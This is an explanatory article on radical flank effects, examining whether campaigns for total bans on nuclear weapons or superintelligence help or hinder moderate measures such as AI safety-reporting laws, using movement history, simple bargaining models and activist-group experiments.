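# Radical flank effects: whether demands for total bans help or hinder moderate arms control and AI policy

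## What a radical flank effect is and how one could be detected

Movements against a dangerous technology tend to split over how much to ask for. Some groups want governments to ban the technology outright, while others ask for a limit that governments might accept now. Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for the influence, good or bad, that a movement's more radical groups have on its more moderate ones. After fifty years of research, they still disagree about whether radicals usually help or hurt the moderates.

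Suppose one organisation demands that a government impose a total ban on the most capable AI systems, and another asks for a law requiring developers to report the results of their safety tests. The government does not intend to pass the ban. Does the demand for it make the reporting law more likely, less likely, or neither?

An absolutist campaign demands complete prohibition or an indefinite halt, whatever methods it uses. An incremental measure is a limit short of prohibition, such as a ceiling on warheads or a safety-reporting law. A veto holder is a government, legislature or official whose consent a measure needs to take effect, so one veto holder can block a measure that most of the public supports.

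The longest record of this split is in nuclear arms control. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also requires all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations, but sets no deadline. Impatience with that arrangement helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It outlaws possession as well as use, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

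The movement to pause or ban advanced AI is much younger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and strong public support for building it.

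### Where the idea came from

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book on the American women's liberation movement. She meant the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) summarises her finding that lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women by pushing for more than the mainstream would attempt.

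The two wings had little in common besides the cause. According to *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* (Freeman, 1979), the younger branch came out of the New Left, distrusted leaders and structure, and staged "hexes" under the name WITCH. This branch had no access to decision makers, and its members wanted to be radical, which ruled out almost anything that looked like lobbying. NOW's founders had learned politics in parties, bureaucracies, unions and the civil rights movement. They lobbied, sued and met officials, and they thought the hexes were silly.

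The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in 1984, in a study of how the funding of moderate black organisations changed as militant ones emerged. He argued in a 1988 book that the turmoil the militants created had been indispensable to black progress, although many people believed it had provoked a white backlash that hurt everyone else.

Haines's work established the two terms that researchers still use. A radical flank effect is positive when the radicals' presence improves the moderates' support, access or policy results, and negative when it harms them.

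Several mechanisms could produce a positive or negative effect. In a contrast effect, a group looks more reasonable beside a more extreme one. Radicals may also create a crisis that the authorities settle by dealing with the moderates. For example, Chenoweth and Schock write that in the United States, collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised. Negative effects can come from guilt by association, where a group looks more extreme because people link it with an extreme one. Radicals can also bring repression on the whole movement, or frighten off participants and outside allies.

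### Gupta's table of gains and losses

"Positive" and "negative" describe only what happens to the moderates. In a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta proposed also recording what happens to the radicals, which gives four combinations.

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement radicalises and drives moderates away: negative radical flank effect |
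| **Radicals lose** | The movement moderates and wins mild concessions: positive radical flank effect | The whole movement grows weaker |

Gupta reserves the term "radical flank effect" for the two cases in which one wing gains while the other loses. Ordinary usage is broader and also counts it as a positive effect when radicals strengthen both themselves and the moderates. The narrower definition highlights a conflict that advocates of a "useful" radical flank can overlook. If a reporting law passes and pressure for a ban then fades, the moderates have benefited from a positive radical flank effect, but the ban campaign has lost. Whether its members should mind depends on whether the law is a step towards a ban or a substitute for one.

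The table also classifies results without showing what caused them. If a ban campaign and a reporting law both gain support in the same year, one may have helped the other, or the public may have become more worried about AI.

### Radical demands and radical methods

Chenoweth and Schock distinguish three ways a group can be radical: in its methods, in the extent of the change it seeks, and in its rhetoric, including how willing it is to compromise. For total bans, the most important distinction is between a radical agenda, which demands more than other groups do, and radical tactics, which are more disruptive or violent than those of other groups.

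Most organisations that want nuclear weapons or superintelligence banned have radical agendas but use lawful tactics. They circulate open letters, brief legislators, attend conferences and hold peaceful demonstrations. The exceptions, such as the Stop AI activists who have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, are a small part of the movement. Most of the research literature, however, is about groups with radical tactics. Chenoweth and Schock's study covers only armed flanks, and they chose campaigns that all had far-reaching goals so that differences in goals would not confound the comparison. Their study therefore provides little evidence about the effects of radical demands.

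*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides direct evidence that radical tactics and radical agendas have different effects, because it varied the two independently. In one experiment, people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. The group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood. Participants then judged a second, moderate group whose description never changed. In this experiment and a second one about climate groups, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda did not.

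That result is a reason for caution in citing disruptive protest as evidence that demanding a ban is useful. It doesn't settle the matter, because the participants were members of the public with no decision to make. Simpson and colleagues suspect that such people respond more to what activists do than to what they say. A legislator negotiating the text of a bill has to attend to the words, so an extreme demand could in principle matter more to veto holders than to survey respondents.

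Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's work on the American anti-abortion movement, which found that moderate organisations could benefit from the more extreme language of rigid ones. Once those organisations turned to violence, the moderates had to distance themselves to avoid harm. Distancing, or publicly rejecting the radicals' methods or demands, can also help moderates when nobody is violent. McCammon, Bergner and Arch, in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), studied the campaign for an equal legal rights amendment in Texas and concluded that conflict inside the women's movement had helped the campaign, partly by giving moderates something to distance themselves from.

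### Moderate compared with whom

Whether a group counts as moderate depends on which groups it is compared with. NOW looked respectable beside WITCH and its hexes, but when NOW kept picketing, some of what Freeman calls its "more respectable" members left in disgust and founded the Women's Equity Action League. To them, NOW was the radical flank. *Waves of Contention* (2015), a study of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, identifies a separate conservative flank that supplies the links to state officials, with moderates as the bridge between it and the radicals. Under that scheme, the organisation that officials deal with may be two steps away from the one demanding a ban.

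How moderate a demand looks depends as much on who is judging it as on the other demands being made. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney 2024), a Leiden bachelor's thesis, reports Gupta's view that the distinction between radicals and moderates is both relational and cognitive, meaning that each group needs the other for contrast and outsiders have to perceive the difference. A partial ban on nuclear tests looks modest to someone who wants abolition and drastic to warhead designers who need tests. If the relevant officials regard everyone who worries about AI as one lobby, a campaign for a ban cannot make a reporting law look mild by comparison, but it can still make the law look like a first step towards the ban.

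### Four results that can come apart

Radicals may help moderates win public support for their group, support for the policy they want, access to officials, or adoption of that policy. These four outcomes need to be considered separately.

Support for a group can rise without support for its cause. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group but made no difference to people's answers on broader animal rights questions, such as how likely they were to eat less meat. Similarly, a group can gain access to policymakers without getting its policies adopted. A ministry may invite a moderate organisation to every consultation for ten years without changing its policy. The sociologist William Gamson therefore separated "acceptance", when authorities recognise a group as a legitimate voice, from "new advantages", when its constituents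 receive something.

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it, and reports that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. A ban campaign might therefore get AI onto a legislature's agenda without influencing what the bill contains. The paper also reports that a movement with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its stated programme but still win substantial benefits for the people it represents. Judging an absolutist campaign only by whether its ban passed would miss any effect it had on moderate proposals.

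These results also differ in timing. Chenoweth and Schock complain that researchers have often treated short-term gains such as money and attention as final outcomes, and they use Haines's funding figures as their example.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

A radical flank effect is the difference between what happened to the moderates and what would have happened to them if the radicals had been absent or milder. Experimenters can set up both situations and compare them, but historians have to infer the second, and their choice of baseline can change whether the radicals seem to have helped or hurt the moderates.

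In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) show how to detect a radical flank effect. They tracked German news articles and reader comments about Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. Their baseline was the trend in attitudes to Fridays for Future associated with coverage of that group itself. As coverage of Last Generation accumulated over the long term, comments at left-leaning outlets grew more favourable to the moderates. The researchers count this as a negative effect because the comments improved less than the baseline implied. Comments at right-leaning outlets grew more hostile, but the researchers find no effect there because the baseline fell just as fast. Both findings differ from what the raw trends alone would suggest.

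Few political cases allow that sort of measurement, but three checks will catch many bad inferences.

The absolutist demand has to come before the measure it supposedly helped, which rules out some familiar stories. Rooney tests Gupta's ideas on the civil rights movement from 1954 to 1970, with the Black Panther Party as the radical flank. The Panthers formed in October 1966, so they cannot have helped to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Voting Rights Act of 1965, although earlier militants might have. The right order is not enough to show a flank effect, however. Mary Nell Morgan, reviewing Haines's book in Southern Changes, explains that he counted civil rights laws as positive flank effects because they met old demands of moderate organisations, which officials had preferred to the radical alternative. But when an old demand succeeds after militants appear, decades of patient legal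 work could explain it about as well as a flank effect.

Researchers can also check whether decision makers gave the radical demand as a reason for acting. This evidence comes from the veto holders themselves, but they have motives to distort it. One minister may not want to admit that protesters had any influence, while another may exaggerate the extremists' strength to sell a compromise to reluctant colleagues. Private minutes and letters are therefore better evidence than speeches. If the records don't mention the demand, that proves little about whether it had an effect.

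Amenta and colleagues note that a movement's constituents may gain political results that the movement did not cause. An election or a change in relations between states can produce such results. A single event can also drive both the demand for a ban and the moderate measure, which makes it difficult to tell whether one caused the other. A serious AI accident, for example, could increase support for a ban campaign and then persuade legislators to require safety reports, without the campaign having influenced any votes.

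The moderates' success or failure may even be what causes radical behaviour. Simpson and colleagues describe a faction that turns to radical tactics as a last resort because a moderate rival is winning all the attention. Looking back, an observer sees radicals alongside successful moderates and credits the radicals with the success. Failure can also lead to radicalisation. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) uses a computer model to simulate protesters whose actions keep failing. Radical leanings spread most when a protester needs to meet many supporters before seeing a failure as a success, and has few chances to discuss it with others. If real movements work this way, radicals will tend to appear where moderates are already losing, and an observer will blame them for a defeat that was already under way. The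 first error makes radicals look more helpful than they were and the second makes them look more harmful, so adjusting every estimate in the same direction cannot correct for reverse causation. Researchers need to know how the moderates were doing before the radicals appeared.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Chenoweth and Schock observe that most studies reporting a positive effect examine one movement, often an American one. They contrast these studies with Gamson's random sample of 53 American challenging groups between 1800 and 1945, in which less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones with the same interests existed. Such a null result is ambiguous, because the average effect can be near zero if radicals help in one country and hurt in another, or if they protect a movement from repression but reduce participation.

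## Bargaining models of when an extreme demand helps a moderate one

Radicals may help moderates in some disputes and hurt them in others, and bargaining theory is one way to predict which. A government compares what it would lose by granting a moderate demand with what it would lose by refusing it, and a more extreme demand in the background may change that comparison. The models below are simple, and none comes from arms control or AI policy, but they help to show which facts about a dispute matter.

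### Gupta's game, move by move

Gupta's 2002 paper contains, along with the table of gains and losses, a game between a movement's moderates and the authority they are lobbying. The moderates move first and choose whether to distance themselves clearly from the radicals. The authority then grants or refuses concessions. If it refuses, the result depends on the authority's strength.

Suppose the moderates distance themselves from the radicals. An authority that concedes can then deal with the moderates alone, so they gain and the radicals lose. This is Gupta's positive radical flank effect. A strong authority that refuses to concede represses the whole movement, and both wings lose. A weak authority that refuses can't repress it, so the movement radicalises and the moderates lose ground to the radicals, which is a negative radical flank effect.

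Now suppose the moderates don't distance themselves from the radicals. Any concession goes to the whole movement, so both wings gain. If the authority refuses to concede, it again represses everyone if it is strong and loses to the whole movement if it is weak.

Distancing is therefore risky when the authority is weak, because moderates who break with the radicals gain only if the authority concedes, while those who stay close gain either way. Moderates may still prefer to break, because an authority that can reward them without rewarding the radicals gives up less by conceding and is more likely to do so. The Texas women's movement described in *Are You One of Those Women?* broke with the radicals and got its amendment. Experiments can test the separate question of whether distancing changes what the public thinks of a group.

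Democratic governments seldom repress people for circulating open letters, so for lawful ban campaigns, a "strong" government is one that can refuse the demand and wait for the campaign to fade. A government with a large majority and no election due for years is strong in this sense.

### When a government would rather concede

Predicting the authority's choice requires some idea of how bad each outcome would be for it. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

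A government is deciding whether to grant a limited rule, such as an AI reporting law. It would lose c under the rule, whether in money, industry support or anything else it cares about, and a larger amount, C, under a total ban. If it refuses the rule, it expects a ban to follow with probability p, perhaps because frustrated voters elect a legislature that favours one. If it grants the rule, that probability is q.

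Refusing has an expected cost of pC, and granting has an expected cost of c + qC. The government concedes when

c + qC < pC, which is the same as c < (p − q)C.

The right-hand side is the leverage that the ban campaign gives the moderates. It measures how much less likely a ban becomes if the government concedes, multiplied by how much the government would dislike a ban. In the table, C is 100 and c is 8.

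| Situation | p | q | Leverage, (p − q)C | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban is a real possibility and the rule would largely head it off | 0.15 | 0.02 | 13 | Concede |
| A ban is a real possibility and the rule would do little to head it off | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | Refuse |
| A ban is unlikely whatever the government does | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 | Refuse |

A demand for a ban that has no prospect of success gives moderates no leverage, however alarming it sounds. When p is 0.03, even a rule that removed all risk of a ban would be worth only 3 to the government, less than the 8 it would lose by adopting the rule. A ban demand can frighten a government into passing a reporting law only if the government thinks the ban might happen. A contrast effect doesn't require this, because the demand can make the law look mild as long as people hear it.

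Calling the limited rule a first step towards the ban also destroys leverage. Raising q from 0.02 to 0.10 is enough to turn acceptance into refusal, even though the ban campaign is as threatening as before. This is awkward for absolutist organisations that want the rule to pass. Their members joined to get a ban, so the natural way to win their support for a reporting law is to describe it as progress towards a ban, but legislators can hear that description too.

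The same arithmetic can produce a negative radical flank effect. With no ban campaign, p and q are both zero, and the government adopts the rule only if c is negative, meaning it wants the rule for its own sake. Suppose c is −1 and a ban campaign appears. The government puts the chance of a ban at 3% if it refuses the rule and 5% if it passes it, because the rule would create an agency that could enforce a ban. Passing the rule now has an expected cost of 4 and refusing it a cost of 3, so the government rejects a rule it would have adopted without the campaign. In this model, the direction of the effect depends on whether the government thinks the rule makes a ban more or less likely.

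Demanding a harsher ban can reduce campaigners' leverage. A harsher ban raises C, but it is usually also less likely. If doubling C to 200 cuts p from 0.15 to 0.05 and leaves q at 0.02, leverage falls from 13 to 6, and the government stops conceding.

### The fear that one concession leads to another

A lot therefore depends on q, and governments have some reason to worry about it. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) formally models Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. It explains this danger through an information cascade, in which people draw conclusions from what others do and act on them, so a small event can set off a large movement.

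*State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024) estimates that when such governments accommodate demands, the number of protests rises by 40% in the following week, as protesters push for more. This does not show that limited rules lead to bans. A week of extra protest may not change the law, and people who can vote and lobby may react differently from people living under a dictatorship. A government should reject limited rules for fear of encouraging a ban only if accepting them would leave a ban nearly as likely as rejecting them would, or more likely.

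Dangerous technologies give the fear more specific grounds. A ceiling on warheads requires governments to count and inspect them, which a ban would also require. A reporting law makes officials define which AI systems are dangerous, and it produces test results that ban campaigners can quote. But the law may also satisfy voters who were only moderately worried, and officials and companies can defend it as sufficient. Moderates can try to lower q further by adding, for instance, a clause that blocks stricter local laws. Absolutists are likely to hate that clause for the same reason it reassures the government.

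### What the inequality leaves out

The model treats everyone's preferences as fixed, but repeated refusal can change them without any visible sign. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* reports a simulation in which a population that radicalises after undeniable failures also stops protesting. In the simulation, a moderate movement prevails only when the authority is responsive and protesters can dispute whether they have failed. A government that refuses a rule because p is only 0.05 today may therefore be raising p for the next round, with no protests to warn it. Because the people are simulated, the result gives reason to doubt that p stays constant but does not measure how fast it grows.

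A ban campaign may also change preferences inside government by convincing officials that the technology is dangerous, which reduces both c and C in their eyes. Leverage shrinks when C falls, but officials who have come to want the limited rule don't need a threat to support it. This persuasion could be the main benefit of an absolutist campaign, and the inequality leaves it out.

Most measures also need the consent of several veto holders, each with its own estimate of p and q. A lower house whose members face an election soon might put p at 0.15, while an upper house whose members are safe for years might put it at 0.03. If both put q at 0.02 and face the costs in the table, the lower house passes the rule and the upper house rejects it. Pressure on the most nervous veto holder therefore achieves nothing unless it also reaches the others.

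Finally, in the model, only the government can reject a proposal. But legislators or states that favour a ban can also defeat a compromise if it needs their votes.

### Activists bargaining with companies

Economists have studied similar bargaining between activists and companies. Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* models a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the target complies and a threat of harm if it refuses. Baron, Neale and Rao's *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) divides the reward and the threat between two groups, so it models radical flank effects.

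In the model, two firms sell technology that identifies internet users for advertisers. PrivacyPlus, a cooperative group, will endorse one firm in return for a privacy policy, and the endorsement is worth $20 to that firm. Stryker, a confrontational group, then campaigns against the other firm. Each firm offers PrivacyPlus a policy, whose strength is measured by the revenue the firm would give up. If neither firm expects favouritism, they bid each other up until the offer equals the $20 reward plus the harm that the winner avoids. The offers reach $50 when Stryker can do $30 of harm, $65 when it can do $45, and $72 when it can do $52. Each extra dollar of harm that Stryker can do therefore raises the offer to PrivacyPlus by a dollar, even though PrivacyPlus itself makes no threats.

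Baron and colleagues then had people play these roles online, with 837 usable responses. Average offers were $8 to $14 below the predicted levels but still rose with the harm. That rise is weaker evidence because the researchers had dropped participants who lowered an offer when the harm increased. The players' opinions of how extreme the two groups were had little effect on the competition for the endorsement, so radicals may be able to give moderates leverage without making them look more reasonable. But the researchers had told the players exactly what each choice would pay, which real officials have to guess.

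Moderates in the experiment didn't always recognize how the radicals helped them. PrivacyPlus could pay to strengthen Stryker's campaign, and a $10 contribution raised the harm by $15, so contributing made sense even for a player who cared only about PrivacyPlus's own results. Still, 32% of the PrivacyPlus players contributed nothing.

The experiment also suggests that a target can limit the pressure it faces by making a small concession early. One of the two firms already had a basic privacy policy. It offered less than its rival on average, yet 69% of PrivacyPlus players selected it when choosing between randomly generated offers. Stryker players who could set a separate budget for each firm spent about $12 against this firm and about $21 against the other. If the same holds for governments, a modest voluntary scheme may reduce pressure from both moderates and radicals for a binding rule.

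Campaigners may have less leverage over governments than this model implies. Stryker can carry out its threat by itself, whereas a campaign for a ban needs a legislature to enact one. The campaign can still deprive a government of votes or good publicity, which would be a separate source of leverage even if p were zero. Each firm also bids high because the other might get the endorsement instead, but a government considering a reporting law usually has no rival bidder, so it can offer just enough to reduce the pressure.

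The model also assumes that Stryker leaves PrivacyPlus's partner alone, but real radicals may still attack a moderate group's partner. Baron and colleagues call this a hold-up problem. The animal rights group PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, until 2009. During that time the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, attacked two of the company's outlets in California. The deal with PETA didn't protect McDonald's from radicals PETA didn't control, so in the terms of the inequality, conceding to the moderates had barely lowered q. Moderate AI groups would face the same difficulty if they promised a legislature that a reporting law would settle the matter.

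Environmental campaigners call this division of labour good cop/bad cop. Baron and colleagues cite the office supplier Staples, which agreed to work with Greenpeace on a forest pledge while the Rainforest Action Network protested at its shops. Lyon's *Good Cop/Bad Cop* brings together researchers, activists from both organisations, and executives from BP and Ford. Such accounts are good evidence that the people involved recognise the tactic, but they can't show how much a company would have conceded without the bad cop.

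### Whether weak radicals are more useful than strong ones

*Strength in Weakness*, a study of the Israeli settlement movement in the West Bank, argues that weak radical flanks help a movement's centre more than strong ones do, contrary to what the credible-threat argument implies. It argues that a weak flank makes the centre look moderate and gives it a bad cop to point to, while a strong flank muddles the movement's message, provokes a backlash and leaves the centre unable to plausibly deny responsibility for what the radicals do. The study finds that weak flanks helped to extend Israeli control of territory in 1967–1983 and again from 1997, while a strong flank in 1990–1996 damaged the settlers' reputation, their election prospects and the spread of settlements.

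Krause and Eiran, in *How Human Boundaries Become State Borders*, describe how weak flanks could act in ways the Israeli state could not. They define radicals by both means and ends, and place a group on the flank if it is small and outside government. Such groups moved onto land without permission, a few people at a time, and the government could disown them. Once they were there, the government had to decide whether to remove Israeli citizens from their homes, rather than whether to build a settlement, and removal was harder to justify to the public. Krause and Eiran count 123 settlements that began this way and 106 that the state planned, although the state's settlements cover considerably more land.

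This mechanism hardly applies to a ban on a technology. Settlers could bring in mobile homes before anyone authorised them, but campaigners can't enact a small part of a ban and then dare the government to repeal it, unless a sympathetic local authority enacts it for them.

The good cop/bad cop mechanism applies more easily. Good Authority's *The price of radical flanks and the conflict in Gaza*, by the same two researchers, describes a bargain from 2012. Settler leaders called on the "hilltop youth", a loose collection of young militants, to resist the demolition of five homes at the Ulpana outpost. The next day, using the hundreds of assembled youths as leverage, the leaders made a deal with the government to exchange the five homes for 300 in a neighbouring settlement. The article warns that such flanks can drag their own side into conflicts that its leaders don't want. The hilltop youth's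 methods included arson and attacks on mosques, so the case is better evidence about radical tactics than about radical demands.

The weak-flank argument fits the inequality if p and q both rise as the radicals grow stronger. A negligible group leaves both near zero. A somewhat stronger one might raise p to 0.15 while q stays at 0.02, because the moderates still lead the movement and can settle the dispute. If the radicals become dominant, p might reach 0.40 and q 0.35, since nobody can promise that a limited rule will satisfy the movement. With C at 100, leverage rises from almost nothing to 13, then falls to 5. On this reading, radicals help most when they are strong enough to worry a government but too weak to take over from the moderates.

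That is plausible, but the Israeli case is weak evidence for the decline when the radical flank is strong. It covers only one movement, and the flank was strong in the same years as a government pledge to build no new settlements and the Oslo Accords. Either could have slowed the settlers regardless of what their radicals did.

### Why a treaty among rivals is different

A government can inspect and fine the companies covered by a reporting law, but no higher authority can make rival governments obey a treaty that limits warheads or the computing power used to train AI systems. Each government has to consider what happens if it complies and its rival does not.

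Let s be the chance that the rival cheats and d the damage this would do to a government that kept its word. The government now accepts the limit when c + sd is less than (p − q)C. In the favourable case from the table, c is 8 and leverage is 13. If s is 0.2 and d is 40, the total cost is 16, and the government refuses a limit that it would have granted as a purely domestic concession. Inspections that cut s to 0.05 bring the cost down to 10, and the government accepts. Years of work on inspection methods might reduce s, but a louder demand for a ban does not.

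How much inspection helps depends on what the rivals want. If each would be content with mutual restraint and fears only complying alone, good inspection may be enough. If each would rather cheat even when certain that the other will comply, as in a prisoner's dilemma, detection has to lead to a response that makes cheating worse for the cheater than complying.

An arms control treaty also restrains the rival, a benefit that a domestic rule doesn't offer. A government that would never cap its arsenal alone may therefore be eager for a cap on both sides. Such a treaty could succeed without any pressure from a ban movement, so its success is not by itself evidence of a radical flank effect.

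Domestic pressure is also likely to be uneven, because a ban movement has most influence where people can organise and vote. Suppose it gives moderates leverage of 13 over one government and none over its rival. The rival can then hold out for better terms, or wait to see whether the first government limits itself without getting anything in return. Officials in the first country will notice this and can cite it as a reason to resist the campaign.

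An international ban is also less credible as a threat. No other state can impose a treaty on a government that refuses to sign it, so for that government p is roughly the chance that it or its successors will choose to sign. Cheating is also more dangerous under a ban, because ten hidden warheads matter far more when the other side has none than when both sides have thousands. A government that thinks this way will put p close to zero, and the demand for a ban then gives moderates very little to bargain with.

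## Controlled experiments on activist groups and on ban messages

Demanding a ban might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, even if the ban has no chance of passing. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to receive different accounts of the radicals and the same account of the moderates. Most of these experiments varied the radicals' actions, not their demands, and the participants were members of the public, not officials.

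### How much the moderates gained

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 participants) and one on climate (1,656 participants). They varied the radicals' demands separately from their tactics, so these experiments come closest to the question of total bans. In the climate experiment, people first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The descriptions also varied its tactics. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of Global Warming Warning, a group that lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

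The table gives average support for the moderate group in each version of the two experiments.

| What people had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

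Averaged over the two agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. That gives about 0.14 in both experiments, a small effect. If someone picked one participant at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time.

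In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates (P = 0.717 for animal rights and 0.707 for climate), although participants did notice it. When the animal rights group wanted to end all human use of animals, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

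One reason may be that the tactics differed more than the agendas. Participants rated the radical tactics 3.3 points more radical than the moderate ones on the 7-point scale, but the radical agenda only 2.3 points more radical than the moderate one. The gap was wider in the climate experiment, at 46 points for tactics and 26 for agendas. A demand that participants found as radical as the radical tactics might have had more effect.

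### Radical demands from a peaceful group

The comparison closest to ban campaigns is between the group with a radical agenda and moderate tactics and the group that was moderate in both respects. The overall result for agendas fits less well because half of the participants had read about activists who threw stones or doused trucks with blood, whereas most ban campaigns are lawful.

In that comparison, support for the moderates was slightly higher in both experiments when the other group had a radical agenda (5.12 versus 4.90, and 70.19 versus 68.44). When the other group used radical tactics, a radical agenda was associated with slightly lower support for the moderates. These differences largely cancel out in the overall average.

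The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that peaceful demands for a ban help moderates a little. Simpson and colleagues report no separate test of this pair of conditions. If their four conditions were about equal in size, the standardised differences are roughly 0.13 and 0.06. Combining them gives about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.19. The true effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the effect of radical tactics. Picking out two conditions after seeing the results also makes a chance difference look more meaningful than it is, and the tests of whether the agenda mattered more when tactics were moderate were not significant (P = 0.064 and 0.366).

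Another tentative finding comes from the animal rights experiment, where a radical agenda made people identify more with the moderate group (P = 0.011), meaning they felt more similar to its members. The climate experiment, which was larger and had better measures, did not reproduce this result (P = 0.170).

These experiments neither show nor rule out that extreme demands help moderates. An experimenter would need about 1,900 people in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Simpson and colleagues had roughly 280 per condition in one experiment and 410 in the other.

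Participants could also support the moderates without backing a law. The moderate animal rights group wanted to raise awareness of how farms treat animals, and participants did not have to weigh the drawbacks of any particular measure.

### Why a contrast might produce support

Simpson and colleagues propose a three-step explanation. Radical tactics by one group make the other look less radical. People like to think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that looks reasonable. They then support that group because they identify with it.

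The climate results fit this account. When the other group used radical tactics, ratings of how radical the moderates' tactics were fell from 19.14 to 14.94, and identification with the moderates rose from 53.78 to 59.02. But the researchers controlled only what people read about the other group. They measured the later steps without manipulating them, so they can't establish which came first. Some participants may have decided to support the moderates and then said they felt similar to them. Earlier research suggests that identification and support influence each other, and that identification has the stronger effect.

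The same data show slight signs of guilt by association. Participants who read about radical tactics thought that other people would approve of the moderates more. Once the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. The researchers suggest that association with the radicals hurt the moderates slightly, but that the benefits outweighed the harm.

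An experiment from another laboratory casts more doubt on the first step. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave 485 people in Britain a fictitious news story about a university planning to offer less sustainable food at its events. A group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. Depending on the version of the story, a second group, SuperGreens, either also protested peacefully or harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard.

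Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when it was presented with the peaceful group and 4.12 when it was presented with the violent one. The standardised effect is 0.50, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. Yet participants rated PlanetVeg slightly more extreme when it was presented with the violent group (2.32 against 2.08), whereas on the contrast account it should have looked less extreme.

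Participants still identified more with PlanetVeg. Dasch and colleagues argue that people sort groups into "us" and "them", and that a violent group makes it easier to see the peaceful one as "us". If that is right, moderates can benefit without looking any milder. It would also help explain why an extreme demand has less effect than violence, since wanting a ban may not mark a stranger as one of "them" the way injuring a guard does.

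### Experiments that found smaller gains or none

In the second experiment by Dasch and colleagues, 455 participants recruited in the United States read about two groups campaigning to ban fracking in Uintah County. Both groups always wanted the ban, so the demand stayed equally radical and only the tactics varied. One group was always peaceful, while the other was either peaceful or violent. When violent, it rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the first group was 3.83 when the other group was violent and 3.56 when it was peaceful, a standardised effect of 0.16 that was not statistically significant.

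The contrast hurt the radicals more. Support for the violent group was 2.70 when the other group was also violent, but 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. Moderates who hope to benefit from the contrast with a radical flank should expect it to reduce support for the radicals.

Dasch and colleagues report that the moderates' gain and the radicals' loss both appear in both experiments once they adjust for how participants rated the other group. That adjustment is hard to trust because the violence greatly lowered support for the group that used it, and people who like one group tend to like the other. Comparing participants with equal support for the violent group therefore means comparing people who differ in other ways, which can create an apparent gain for the moderates.

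In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the university food experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates (a standardised effect of 0.03) or in identification with them (−0.04).

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, which was preregistered and used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The researchers found no evidence that extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate climate group.

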